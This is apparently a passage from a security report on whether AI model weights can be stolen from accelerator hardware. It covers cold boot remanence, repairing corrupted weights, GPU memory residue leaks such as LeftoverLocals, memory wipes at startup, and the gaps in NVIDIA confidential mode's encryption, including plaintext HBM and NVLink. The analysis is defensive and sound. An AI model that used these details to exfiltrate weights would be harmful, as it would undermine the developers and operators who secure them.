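These errors are the easiest for a thief to repair. Any bfloat16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the highest exponent bit, and nearly all trained weights are that small. Setting that bit to 0 everywhere therefore removes the enormous values while changing few correct weights. The next few exponent bits are usually 1, and an error there shrinks the weight almost to zero, which amounts to deleting one connection. Models often tolerate a fair number of deletions. Wrong signs and mantissa bits are harder to find because the damaged weight still looks plausible.

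Errors in a four-bit weight's own bits cannot make it extremely large, since the format has only 16 possible values. But each group of weights shares a scale factor, and an error in that factor alters every weight in the group.

Datacenter memory also tends to store check bits for correcting errors. Commonly, eight check bits protect each block of 64 data bits and can correct any single error among the 72 bits. If an attacker could read the memory with this correction still working, 99.8 percent of blocks would come out right at a bit error rate of 0.1 percent, 84 percent at 1 percent, and only 0.5 percent at 10 percent. Halderman and colleagues noted that error correction could help an attacker when the memory has barely faded.

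### Models and encryption keys

An encryption key by itself is useless if even one of its 256 bits is wrong. If each bit had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, only about 8 percent of keys would be intact. A model may still answer nearly as well as before with many of its weights slightly off, because it adds up thousands of products at each step and small errors in them partly cancel out.

But keys can be easier to recover than weights. Software that uses AES, the standard cipher, usually keeps an expanded key in memory. For a 256-bit key, the expanded version has 1,920 bits, all calculated from the original 256. The extra bits work like an error-correcting code. Halderman and colleagues could rebuild nearly any 128-bit AES key within seconds when 10 percent of the bits had decayed. *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack* (Zimerman, Nachmani and Wolf, 2021) cites a method for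 256-bit keys that succeeded 99.4 percent of the time after 65 percent of the charged bits had decayed, and improves on it.

Weights have no comparable redundancy. At an error rate of 10 percent, a thief would do better to look in host memory for the key to the server's encrypted drive, which may hold a perfect copy of the model.

### DeepFreeze: a model recovered from chilled memory

In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) recovered complete models by cold boot. They plugged Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB accelerator, into a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, and read the Pi's main memory rather than the accelerator's. (The paper calls this memory SRAM, but a Raspberry Pi's main memory is DRAM.) Encrypting the model file gave no protection because the Pi had to decrypt the model before sending it to the stick.

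The researchers chilled the Pi's memory chip while the model was running, restarted the Pi with their own software, and copied what remained. At −30 °C they recovered 99.96 percent of the data. Recovery fell to 99 percent at −20 °C and 62 percent at −10 °C. Repeating the attack five times and taking a majority vote on each bit hardly helped, because the same cells mostly failed each time.

The researchers recovered six small image classifiers this way. A structured text file described each model's layers, and its strict syntax made errors easy to repair, so they recovered the architecture in all 100 attempts per model. They treated any weight outside the range from −5 to 5, or closer to zero than 0.00001, as damaged, and halved or doubled it until it fell within those limits. The recovered models lost at most 0.5 percent of the originals' accuracy, in relative terms.

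The paper reports an error rate of 0.04 percent in the weights, but its figures for individual bits imply errors in only about 0.005 percent of 32-bit weights. The copy was nearly perfect by either figure, so the small loss of accuracy is only weak evidence of how much damage a model can tolerate.

In a second experiment, more informative on this point, Won and colleagues applied error rates from earlier cold boot work, with 1 percent of ones turning into zeros and 0.1 percent of zeros turning into ones. Accuracy now fell by as much as 70 percent, even after they removed implausible values. To repair the models, they used knowledge distillation, which trains the damaged copy to imitate the original's outputs. With 10,000 unlabeled images from a different collection, their best version reduced the accuracy loss to between 3 and 8 percent for models trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs.

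The damaged weights were still useful. With a tenth of the original training images, one repaired model ended up 3.6 percent less accurate than the original, while the same architecture trained from scratch was 34 percent less accurate. But the repair used distillation, which requires querying the original model. A thief who stole a commercial language model could perhaps query the public service, although such services usually return text rather than the full set of probabilities this method used.

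The conditions were much easier than in a data center. The Pi's memory chip was exposed, it started from a removable card that the researchers could swap, and it didn't clear its main memory while starting. Each model was small and complete, with its description nearby. Datacenter HBM is hot and covered, and may hold only one shard of a model. Since the Pi had already lost 38 percent of its data at −10 °C, *DeepFreeze* gives little reason to expect much data to survive in an accelerator that lost power at 80 °C. It is a better guide to the risk to host memory in a workstation or an edge device (a small computer that runs a model outside the data center).

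### SRAM and long-term imprinting

SRAM, which accelerators use for caches and registers, also keeps its state for a short time without power. According to *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale* (2009), the time varies greatly between chips and depends largely on temperature. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks describe an attack called Volt Boot that doesn't require cooling the chip. Modern chips often supply power to different parts separately, and the attack exploits this to keep the SRAM powered while the rest of the chip restarts. An attacker would recover few weights this way from a datacenter accelerator, because the caches are tiny compared with the HBM and their contents change constantly.

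Imprinting, or burn-in, is a different effect, in which the semiconductor changes slightly because a memory cell has stored the same value for a long time. Halderman and colleagues cite the computer scientist Peter Gutmann, who for this reason advised against keeping a key in one memory location for more than several minutes. Model weights seem a natural candidate for imprinting, because serving software may leave them in the same cells for weeks. An imprint doesn't depend on stored charge, so it could in principle survive a power cut and a long journey.

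Reading an imprint left in memory cells would require detecting tiny physical differences across billions of them, and none of the cold boot experiments recovered data this way. Such an attack is a remote possibility for HBM and has not been demonstrated. Periodically moving the weights to new addresses, as the CloakLM defense does for other reasons, would probably make any imprint harder to read.

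## Whether a stolen card can be made to give up what is left

If any data remains on the card after a theft, the thief still has to read it, and how hard that is depends mainly on how the memory is attached.

### Reaching the memory chips

A person can move a socketed memory module to another computer by hand, as Yitbarek and colleagues did in about five seconds.

GDDR chips are soldered to the board, so a technician has to melt the solder to remove one. The usual lead-free solder melts at about 220 °C. Forensic laboratories remove flash chips from phones this way, because flash can keep its data through the heat, whereas DRAM can't. By the rule of thumb for heat, three seconds of retention at 20 °C would shrink to about three microseconds at 220 °C. The rule may well fail so far outside the tested range, but heat clearly makes the thief's task harder.

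HBM is even harder to move. Each stack sits beside the processor in a sealed package, on a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. In the generations up to HBM3E, a stack's 1,024 data lines run to the processor, not to the package's external contacts. To read a stack elsewhere, someone would have to open the package, free the stack from joints about a twentieth of a millimeter apart, and bond it to another base with a working memory controller. Factories do this bonding with specialized machines and heat. Even a laboratory that managed it without breaking the stack would probably need hours, and the data lasts seconds. Extreme cold would extend that time, but nobody can keep the memory frozen while melting the joints that hold it.

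The only practical way to read GDDR or HBM is therefore through the processor already wired to it. The thief has to power the card up again so that its memory controller resumes refreshing the DRAM and can read what is left. This works only if the card does not erase its memory while starting.

### What happens when the card restarts

A modern GPU runs its own firmware before the host computer's driver loads. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and B300, a small security processor starts as soon as the card has power. This processor has finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

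*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the H100 starts up by intercepting exchanges between NVIDIA's software and the card and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. The card's processors start one after another, and each runs only firmware with a valid signature. A thief therefore can't simply install home-made firmware that restarts the memory and copies out its contents.

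Signatures don't protect old data by themselves, because a thief can also run NVIDIA's genuine firmware and driver. In the H100's ordinary mode, an administrator of the host computer can freely read the GPU's memory over PCIe. A thief could therefore read any old data still in memory, unless one of the genuine startup steps overwrites it first.

An early step sets up the memory controller. The Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)* describes how firmware on the older Ampere generation programs the memory timings, power sequence and clocks before the driver loads. After a power cut, nothing refreshes the DRAM until the controller is running, so this step lengthens the time without refresh. Fast memory also needs training, in which the controller writes test patterns and reads them back to adjust its timing. Training overwrites whatever was at the test addresses, which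 are probably a small part of the memory.

Systems with error correction commonly overwrite all of their memory with known values before using it. After a power cut, the check bits no longer match the data, so reading the memory without this step would produce errors almost everywhere.

Maurice, Neumann and colleagues observed this effect in tests published in 2014 in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*. They wrote identifiable strings to the memory of an NVIDIA Tesla card, restarted or reset it, and searched for the strings. The strings survived a soft reboot (a restart without a power cut) or a GPU reset only if error correction was off. None survived a hard reboot, whatever the setting.

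Maurice and colleagues concluded that the card cleared its memory as a side effect of error correction, not for security. The clearing happened when the driver loaded, so a setting that kept the driver loaded between programs left the old data in place. Datacenter accelerators normally use error correction, so a restart probably clears many of them too. But the tested cards predate HBM, and a limited search found no NVIDIA document stating when current cards initialize their full memory.

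The best-documented wipe is in the H100's confidential mode, which is meant to keep the machine's operator out of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues, drawing on NVIDIA's patents, describe a reset in which a processor called SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the rest of the machine can access it. The card stores its mode setting in a small permanent memory, so the setting can survive a power cut. Turning confidential mode off wouldn't help a thief, because the change takes effect only after a reset that wipes the memory.

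Another memory wipe is there to let the GPU start up, not to keep data secret. *gpu* (Wang, 2025) is a proposed change to an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs. When an operator divides a GPU among the maximum number of virtual machines, the firmware needs to reserve more than 256 MB of the card's memory. A scrubbing program then has to run before any other firmware, or startup hangs. Wang doesn't say how much of the memory the program clears.

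While the card is running, the driver also scrubs memory pages that programs release, which keeps the next program from reading their contents. But if the card loses power while a program is still working, the program never releases its pages, so the driver doesn't scrub them.

| Startup step | Documented effect on old data | Products and modes | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checks | None, but they block substitute firmware | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Much of the internal sequence |
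| Memory setup and training | Setup itself need not erase anything | Ampere, for setup | How much training overwrites |
| Error-correction initialization | No test data remained | Tesla card from the early 2010s, correction on | Current HBM cards |
| Scrub at reset | Wiped before the host can reach it | H100, confidential mode | Ordinary mode |
| Scrub before other firmware | Wiped, to an unstated extent | NVIDIA GPUs with more than 256 MB reserved | How much memory it covers |
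| Driver start-up | New firmware overwrites part of the memory | H100 | The rest of the memory |

The same search found no comparable description of how AMD's or Google's accelerators start up. If someone restarted an accelerator in ordinary mode without cutting the power, or after cutting it for only a moment, the operator should assume that data could have survived. For an H100 in confidential mode, there is a documented reason to think it would not.

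### Debug ports and their lockout

Chipmakers build debug ports into their processors, most commonly using a standard called JTAG. Engineers use these ports to stop a processor and inspect its registers and memory. An open port on a stolen card might let a thief read memory without the driver, and perhaps skip some of the startup steps.

Before selling a chip, manufacturers usually restrict access to its debug port, either by permanently blowing tiny fuses inside the chip or by requiring a cryptographic key. Public documents contain little information about how this works on datacenter GPUs, so an operator has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that the port is secure.

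Researchers have defeated such locks on simpler chips, reopening the debug ports of some microcontrollers by briefly disturbing the supply voltage. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, class this technique, called voltage glitching, as non-invasive because it leaves the chip's casing intact. A datacenter GPU is a far more complicated target. An open port would also be of little use until the memory controller was refreshing the DRAM again, and by then most of the startup steps might already have run.

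Gu and colleagues tested what the host computer can read from the H100's control registers over PCIe. They scanned the entire 16 MB register space, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02 percent did, or 1,042 fields. The scan didn't show that any of these fields exposes memory, but the researchers couldn't determine what every field does and urged NVIDIA to explain them.

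### Residue in memory that still has power

Many reports of data recovered from GPUs concern residue, which is intact data left in powered memory because no software or hardware cleared it. Residue can last indefinitely while the refresh circuit keeps running. It is easy to confuse with remanence, which occurs in unpowered memory.

Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, recovered images that other programs had left on AMD and Nvidia cards. Their program, which needed no special privileges, filled the free GPU memory with a fixed value, waited for another application to close, and copied whatever the application had left behind.

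The memory contained no record of each image's width, so the researchers worked it out from the pixels. Neighboring rows of a photograph look alike, so the pixel data has a pattern that repeats once per row. They recovered all 29 test images on a single machine. They also recovered parts of a Gmail inbox displayed in Chrome, lines of text from Adobe Reader and nearly complete pictures from the image editor GIMP. This method wouldn't reconstruct a language model, because neighboring rows of a weight matrix generally don't resemble each other.

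In a second test, the attacker's virtual machine started only after the victim's had shut down. It still recovered 25 of the 29 images completely and two partly. The researchers had to keep the physical machine running in between, because restarting it would have reset the GPU and its memory.

### LeftoverLocals

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) extended this kind of attack to language models. The security company examined local memory, a small working area inside each of a GPU's compute units. Its program repeatedly started a short GPU task that read this memory before writing to it. On affected GPUs, the task read values left by another user's program.

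An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, leaked about 5.5 MB every time the victim's software ran a GPU task. For a seven-billion-parameter model with about 33 layers, this added up to roughly 181 MB per query.

About 80 MB of that was weights, less than 2 percent of the model at the five bits per parameter used in the test. Trail of Bits used these weights only to identify which public model the victim was running. An attacker could then download the full model, capture the roughly 4 KB of input to its last layer, and compute the chatbot's reply. An attacker couldn't download a secret model, so the same leak would expose scattered pieces of weights and working data, but probably not a readable conversation.

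The company tested 11 devices from seven vendors. The table gives the position at disclosure in January 2024, with AMD's later fixes.

| GPU vendor | Affected? | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Optional mode, available from May 2024 |
| Apple | Yes, some devices | Included in A17 and M3 chips; an M2 MacBook Air still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware 2.07 for some devices |
| Imagination | Yes, according to Google's tests | Software release in December 2023 |
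| Nvidia and Arm | No, according to the vendors | None needed |
| Intel | No leak in the tests | None announced |

AMD is the most relevant vendor here because its datacenter accelerators were affected. Its bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, lists fixes for the Instinct MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X, among others. The new mode prevents processes from running side by side on a GPU and clears registers between them. It is off until an administrator turns it on, and AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that several processes would otherwise share.

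Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation* describes the clearing program in AMD's Linux driver, which wipes local memory and registers between workloads. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes a second leak, in which a malicious program could read pixel data left in the registers. AMD offers the same kind of clearing mode against this leak.

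All of these attacks need the attacker's software to run on a powered GPU that the victim also uses. LeftoverLocals had to run while the victim's model was running, and it mostly read temporary data from local memory, which is SRAM and fades once the power is off. An operator who shares GPUs among customers should install the fixes, but they don't change what a thief can read from an unplugged card.

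### When residue matters in a theft

Residue becomes a physical security problem when a machine or card changes hands without losing power.

The simplest case is a warm reboot. *The Palinopsia Bug*, hsmr's spare-time study of four laptops, found that the contents of video memory survived a reboot on three or all four of them (the write-up gives both figures). In one test, hsmr opened a document in Windows, restarted the laptop with a different operating system, and recovered partly legible images of the screen. In another, hsmr recovered pieces of a private encryption key after a session in Tails, an operating system designed to leave no traces.

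Old consumer laptops are a poor guide to datacenter accelerators, which usually have error correction. Still, anyone with access to a server might be able to restart it with their own operating system and look for leftover data before stealing any hardware. hsmr recommends turning a computer off after working with sensitive data, and the same precaution works for an accelerator.

Rented accelerators pass from one customer to another, often while the machine stays on. Maurice and colleagues, working on their own test equipment with error correction off, recovered data that a previous virtual machine had left behind. Amazon told them it was already addressing the problem before assigning machines to new users, but gave no details of how it cleaned the memory.

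In a more recent experiment, Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues rented Alveo U280 accelerator cards on a public research cloud (*Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms*, 2024). The card is built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. When a user logged out, the system erased the circuit that controlled the card's DDR4 memory, so the memory was no longer refreshed but still had power. The next user could log in about 17 minutes later.

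By then, 86 percent of the bits were still correct. A photograph the researchers had stored was recognizable, with a purplish tint, but if the errors were random, only about 55 percent of 4-bit weights and 9 percent of 16-bit weights would have been intact. The data still lasted far longer than the two minutes 3mdeb measured for its best module after a power cut, although differences between the modules may explain part of the gap.

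Zhang and colleagues didn't test the card's HBM. A GPU's memory controller is also a permanent part of the chip, so it normally keeps refreshing the memory between users, and any leftover data stays intact until something overwrites it.

A thief could also try to keep a card powered while removing it. Microsoft's *Why did the display become a snapshot of the last time* describes this happening by accident. Someone unplugging a monitor had jiggled a video card loose, so its power pins still made contact but its data pins didn't. The card retained the contents of its memory and kept displaying the same image until the computer was turned off.

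Doing this deliberately with an accelerator would be much harder. The card would need a second power supply before it left the slot, and a server module's power contacts are out of reach underneath it. Connecting the card to another computer would also normally reset it, which would rerun the startup steps that may erase the memory. Someone could more plausibly take or move an entire server while keeping it powered, because every connection inside would stay in place. An operator investigating a missing server should therefore find out when it lost power, not just when it left the room.

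### Opening the chip in a laboratory

A well-equipped laboratory could try to reach the memory by opening the chip's package. Wang and Oswald distinguish semi-invasive attacks, which expose part of the chip so that a laser or other light can disturb it, from invasive attacks, which probe or modify its circuits directly. Typical tools include acid or plasma to remove the package, a station with microscopic probes, and a focused ion beam that can cut and rebuild tiny wires. Universities and companies that analyze failed chips have this equipment, so a well-funded attacker might get access to it.

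Gu and colleagues exclude probing of HBM inside the package from the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential computing. They describe it as technically challenging and highly likely to permanently damage the silicon, because modern GPUs have many layers of packaging and densely packed connections. They give no figures for cost, time or success rate. The exclusion means that the product doesn't promise to stop such an attack, which may still be possible.

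Time is the biggest obstacle to recovering weights this way. Opening and preparing a package is likely to take hours or days, and the data in an unpowered card's DRAM will have faded by then. The attacker would therefore have to expose the wiring while the GPU kept running, even though its cooling hardware covers the package. An H100 with five HBM stacks has 5,120 memory data lines. Probing a few of them would yield only fragments of the weights, and each additional probe increases the risk of breaking something.

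A laboratory could take as long as it liked to examine the data that a stolen card keeps without power, such as the firmware in its flash memory and the identity key that NVIDIA burns into the H100's fuses. Someone who extracted that key might be able to impersonate the GPU, but couldn't use it to recover weights that had already faded from the card's memory.

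## Which memories and links are encrypted

A thief can't use encrypted data without the key, however long the memory retains it. When turned on, NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts data in host memory and on the PCIe link, but the H100 still keeps the weights unencrypted in its HBM.

Confidential mode is NVIDIA's form of confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation and encryption to hide a workload from whoever operates the machine. Its main purpose is to let customers use a cloud company's servers without having to trust the company's staff. It can also help protect the workload if the GPU is stolen, but only if the mode was on at the time.

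### How confidential mode works

Setup first requires a CPU that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Either one can run a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the host's operating system can start and stop but can't inspect. The model's software and NVIDIA's driver run inside this virtual machine. The CPU's memory controller encrypts the virtual machine's private memory with a temporary key.

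The GPU starts with signed firmware and blocks outside access to most of its memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives 90 percent as an example of how much memory this protected region can cover. Firewalls in the GPU stop the host and neighboring GPUs from reading this region directly.

Next, the driver and the GPU agree on keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). They send each other values over an open line and compute the same secret from them, which an eavesdropper can't do. They then derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys for an H100, 32 of them for the copy engines, the circuits that move large amounts of data.

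Before the GPU may do any work, it has to pass attestation by proving its identity and configuration with a signed report. The report contains 64 measurements, most of them cryptographic fingerprints of firmware and settings. A verifier checks that the signature leads back to NVIDIA through a chain of certificates and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for each firmware and driver version.

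The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, a part of host memory that both the GPU and the virtual machine can reach. A copy engine fetches the data over PCIe, decrypts it and writes the plaintext into the protected region. Anyone who reads the buffer or records traffic on the link should get only encrypted data.

The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message, and the tag no longer matches if someone alters the contents. Both sides also count messages and use the count in the encryption. If an attacker records a valid message and sends it again, the receiver rejects it because the count has already moved on.

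Blackwell GPUs can in principle work without the bounce buffer. With a compatible CPU, the hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic, and the GPU can access the virtual machine's memory directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur present this as an alternative, but Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver still supported only bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026.

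### Releasing the weights' key after attestation

Attestation also gives a model's owner some control over where the model runs. The owner delivers the weights as an encrypted file and keeps the key on a separate server, often called a key broker. In an NVIDIA reference design, the model provider controls the encrypted model and its keys, and releases the keys only after attestation succeeds.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes how a standard from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, checks a workload before giving it the key to the model weights. The protected workload first asks a broker for a single-use challenge. The CPU and, if required, the GPU then produce signed evidence that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running software and to a temporary encryption key for this launch. The broker checks the certificates,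 signatures and revocation status. If everything matches the owner's conditions, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this workload can decrypt it. An attacker can't reuse old evidence, because it contains an old challenge.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Its public test suite is weaker evidence, because all 91 tests use artificial certificates and none verifies a GPU's signature.

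Once the virtual machine has the key, it decrypts the weights in its private memory. The driver encrypts them again with a session key, and the GPU decrypts them into HBM. A thief who takes the whole server after it loses power therefore gets the encrypted file but not the key, unless software saved the key or a plaintext copy of the weights to a drive.

Attestation establishes what the hardware is and how it is configured, but not where it is. A stolen server is still genuine, so a thief who reconnected it with its original software might pass the check if the broker accepted requests from any location. Each GPU has its own identity key, so the owner can tell the broker to refuse a stolen card. A valid signature also doesn't rule out that an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip, and physical attacks on confidential computing hardware have succeeded.

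Key release matters more as developers place models on other companies' premises. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on October 21, 2026, for developers of leading models who want to run them on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies or business customers. NVIDIA says the developer operates and verifies the software environment, while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. The provider's staff still have physical access to the servers.

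### Why the H100's HBM is not encrypted

Most confidential computing on CPUs encrypts memory. NVIDIA's designers did not encrypt the H100's HBM because they considered memory inside the package secure against common physical attack tools, such as interposers. An interposer is a device placed between a chip and its memory or connector to record or alter the traffic. Gu, Stephen and colleagues confirm that the GPU relies solely on access control to protect this memory.

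Access control works only while a functioning chip enforces it. The firewall can block requests from the host, but the weights in HBM are still unencrypted. Someone who managed to probe the wiring between the processor and the HBM would bypass the firewall and read them in plaintext. If the HBM were encrypted, the data they collected would be useless without a key from inside the processor.

Researchers trust HBM because of how it is built. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, by Yang, Sonji and Jog, says an attacker is unlikely to be able to intercept or modify the tiny connections inside each stack and between the stacks and the processor. *LÆGIS*, by Yang and Jog, traces this assumption to Graviton, a 2018 research design for confidential computing on GPUs, and cites many later papers that adopt it. This shows broad agreement that the attack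 is hard, but it is much weaker evidence that a well-equipped laboratory would fail, because the later papers mostly repeat the assumption from earlier ones.

Nertney and Mandakolathur set out which threats confidential mode is meant to address:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Software attacks | Sophisticated physical attacks |
| Basic physical attacks | Denial of service |
| Software rollback, meaning a return to older, vulnerable versions | |
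| Cryptographic attacks | |
| Data rollback and replay | |

Their example of a basic physical attack is an interposer on PCIe or on the ordinary DDR memory used in hosts. The mode also disables the GPU's JTAG debug port and blocks access to customers' data through the server's remote-management controller. Both measures would hinder a thief trying to read a card while it was running in this mode.

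Gu, Stephen and colleagues note that an adversary could pull the GPU out of its slot, but that people generally class this as denial of service. Confidential mode therefore isn't meant to prevent theft, but it is meant to keep the data secret from someone who has physical access and uses only basic methods.

### Coverage by product

Each GPU generation encrypts more of the links, but memory encryption depends more on where the memory chips are than on the generation. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses GDDR chips on the circuit board, where an attacker could reach the wiring. NVIDIA (2025) says in its release notes that the card encrypts traffic between the GPU and this memory. It describes no such encryption for the B200, which uses HBM inside the GPU package.

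| Product, in confidential mode | Accelerator memory | PCIe | NVLink between GPUs | Host memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | HBM, plaintext | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Plaintext | Encrypted by the CPU for the confidential virtual machine |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | HBM, no encryption documented | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs | As for Hopper |
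| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | GDDR, encrypted | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | The card has no NVLink | As for Hopper |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | HBM4, no encryption documented | Encrypted in the link hardware | Encrypted across the rack | Vera CPU supports confidential computing; details of memory encryption not given |

Memory chips don't decrypt what they store, so the RTX PRO 6000's GDDR chips should contain encrypted data. If a thief managed to read the chips before the data faded, it would be useless without the key. The H100's HBM isn't encrypted, so a thief who managed to read it in time would have the weights.

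In the mode that gives eight Hopper GPUs to one virtual machine, data crosses the NVLink connections between them unencrypted. When a model split across these GPUs answers questions, the traffic is mainly activations and partial results, so a recording of it would probably reveal more about customers' conversations than about the weights. However, a recording could expose weights if software copied them from one GPU to another over NVLink.

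In August 2025, a confidential virtual machine could use only one B200 GPU, which ruled out the largest models. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, it can now use up to eight B200s or B300s with encrypted NVLink.

Confidential computing on a Blackwell GPU needs a protected host, so the CPU must support it too. NVIDIA lists the mode as not available on its Grace CPU, which many Blackwell racks use, and as supported on Grace's successor, Vera. An operator who knows only that a stolen GPU was a Blackwell therefore can't tell whether the weights were encrypted on their way to it.

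### What Rubin encrypts

For the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA lists encryption for PCIe, for NVLink between GPUs, and for the NVLink-C2C connections between CPUs and GPUs and between CPUs. It also lists TDISP, a protocol for bringing a device into the trusted environment. These all concern communication between chips or devices, and NVIDIA doesn't mention HBM4 in the list. VentureBeat reports more broadly that the system "encrypts every bus" across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which, taken literally, would include the connections between each GPU and its HBM4 stacks.

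NVIDIA's product page also says that the rack protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". That could mean encryption, but the same words would also describe the H100's firewalls. Until NVIDIA says otherwise, a defender should assume that a running Rubin GPU holds plaintext weights in its HBM4, as an H100 does in its HBM.

The CPU's memory can also hold weights. Vera's DRAM comes on replaceable modules called SOCAMMs, so a thief might be able to chill and remove them like ordinary memory modules. CPU-based confidential computing normally encrypts private memory, so it probably does here, but NVIDIA's list covers links and doesn't include CPU memory. An operator who keeps weights there would need to confirm with NVIDIA that the memory is encrypted.

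### AMD, Google and other accelerators

Much less is public about other vendors. A limited search found no AMD document describing an equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode for AMD's Instinct accelerators, although AMD's SEV-SNP protects the host for NVIDIA's mode. Yang and colleagues assume that packaging protects the HBM in AMD's MI325X from physical attack, as they do for the H100, but this assumption about the hardware does not describe an AMD security feature.

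VentureBeat contrasts Rubin with AMD's Helios rack, for which AMD emphasizes open standards. Open standards can include link encryption, so AMD's emphasis on them is weak evidence of which connections Helios encrypts.

Google's AI accelerators, called TPUs, do not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator, according to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. This post is the only source found on the question, and it is a secondary one. It discusses events from late 2025, so the situation may have changed. elsiejang1 also writes that Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and NVIDIA GPUs. When a developer runs the same weights on several kinds of hardware, the weights are only as secure as they are on the least protected kind, because a thief needs only one complete copy.

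Gu and colleagues note that researchers have also studied confidential computing for other AI chips, including IPUs and NPUs. Designers of these chips can often change the hardware, whereas outside researchers have to take NVIDIA's GPUs as they are. For any of these accelerators, an operator should assume that the memory and the link are unencrypted unless a document specifically says they are encrypted.

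### What encrypting HBM would cost

NVIDIA's stated reason for leaving HBM unencrypted is that it is hard to attack. Cost is an obvious second reason, since the processor would have to decrypt every weight each time it read it. Rubin's HBM4 can deliver 22 TB per second. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the number of operations would be

22 × 10¹² bytes per second ÷ 16 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² per second

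A pipelined AES engine works on several blocks at once, each at a different stage, and can finish one per clock cycle. At 2 GHz, that is two billion blocks a second, so Rubin would need about 700 engines. Its eight HBM4 stacks have 32 channels each, so that is about three engines per channel.

Each engine might take on the order of a million transistors. Seven hundred engines would then need about 0.7 billion transistors, or 0.2 percent of the 336 billion in a Rubin GPU. This rough estimate leaves out wiring, key storage and testing, but even several times as many transistors would be a small part of the chip.

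Power could be a bigger problem. The memory transfers 176 trillion bits per second at full speed, so an engine that used one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) to encrypt each bit would add 176 watts, and one ten times as efficient would add about 18 watts. For comparison, NVIDIA limited each B300 to 1,100 watts in its tests of confidential mode. Without measurements of an AES engine made with Rubin's manufacturing process, it isn't clear which figure is closer.

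The encryption method also affects how much memory is left for other data. Yang and Jog compare two methods that CPU makers already use. Counter-mode designs store a counter and an authentication code for each small piece of memory, along with a tree of further codes to detect when someone replaces current data with an older copy. Intel's SGX, an earlier form of confidential computing, reserved 25 percent of its protected memory for this information. The same share of Rubin's 288 GB would be 72 GB, enough to hold the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits.

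Intel's TDX encrypts memory with AES-XTS, which mixes the data's location into the encryption and stores no counters, so it takes up no extra memory. It needs an additional AES operation for each unit of data, which with 64-byte units would raise Rubin's requirement from about 700 engines to 860. Encrypting the same data at the same address also gives the same result each time, which can help an attacker who watches a running machine. This weakness matters little against a thief who reads a stolen card's memory once. The thief wants to read the weights, not replace them with an older copy, so the tree would add overhead but almost no protection.

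The RTX PRO 6000 is the best evidence that a GPU can encrypt its memory at high speed. Its GDDR runs at about 1.6 TB per second, which by the same arithmetic takes about 50 engines to encrypt. Rubin would need 14 times as many. NVIDIA's release notes don't give the encryption method or its effect on speed.

Published speed measurements of confidential mode are easy to misread as evidence about which memories are encrypted. Yang, Sonji and Jog found that transfers to and from an H100 in this mode reached only about 3 GB per second, because the CPU encrypted the data in software. At that rate, loading a 70 GB model would take at least 23 seconds. Programs whose data was already in HBM took about as long as without confidential mode, as expected, since the GPU didn't encrypt its HBM.

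The slowdown is worse when software keeps moving data between host and GPU memory. Yang and Jog measured software encryption at 1.3 GB per second for NVIDIA's system that moves memory pages automatically. In one test with aggressive prefetching, encryption took more than 70 percent of the CPU time spent handling page requests. They propose encrypting pages in advance, which made programs 2.2 times as fast on average in simulation. Their design stores the counters it needs in HBM, so it too is secure only if nobody can read or alter that memory.

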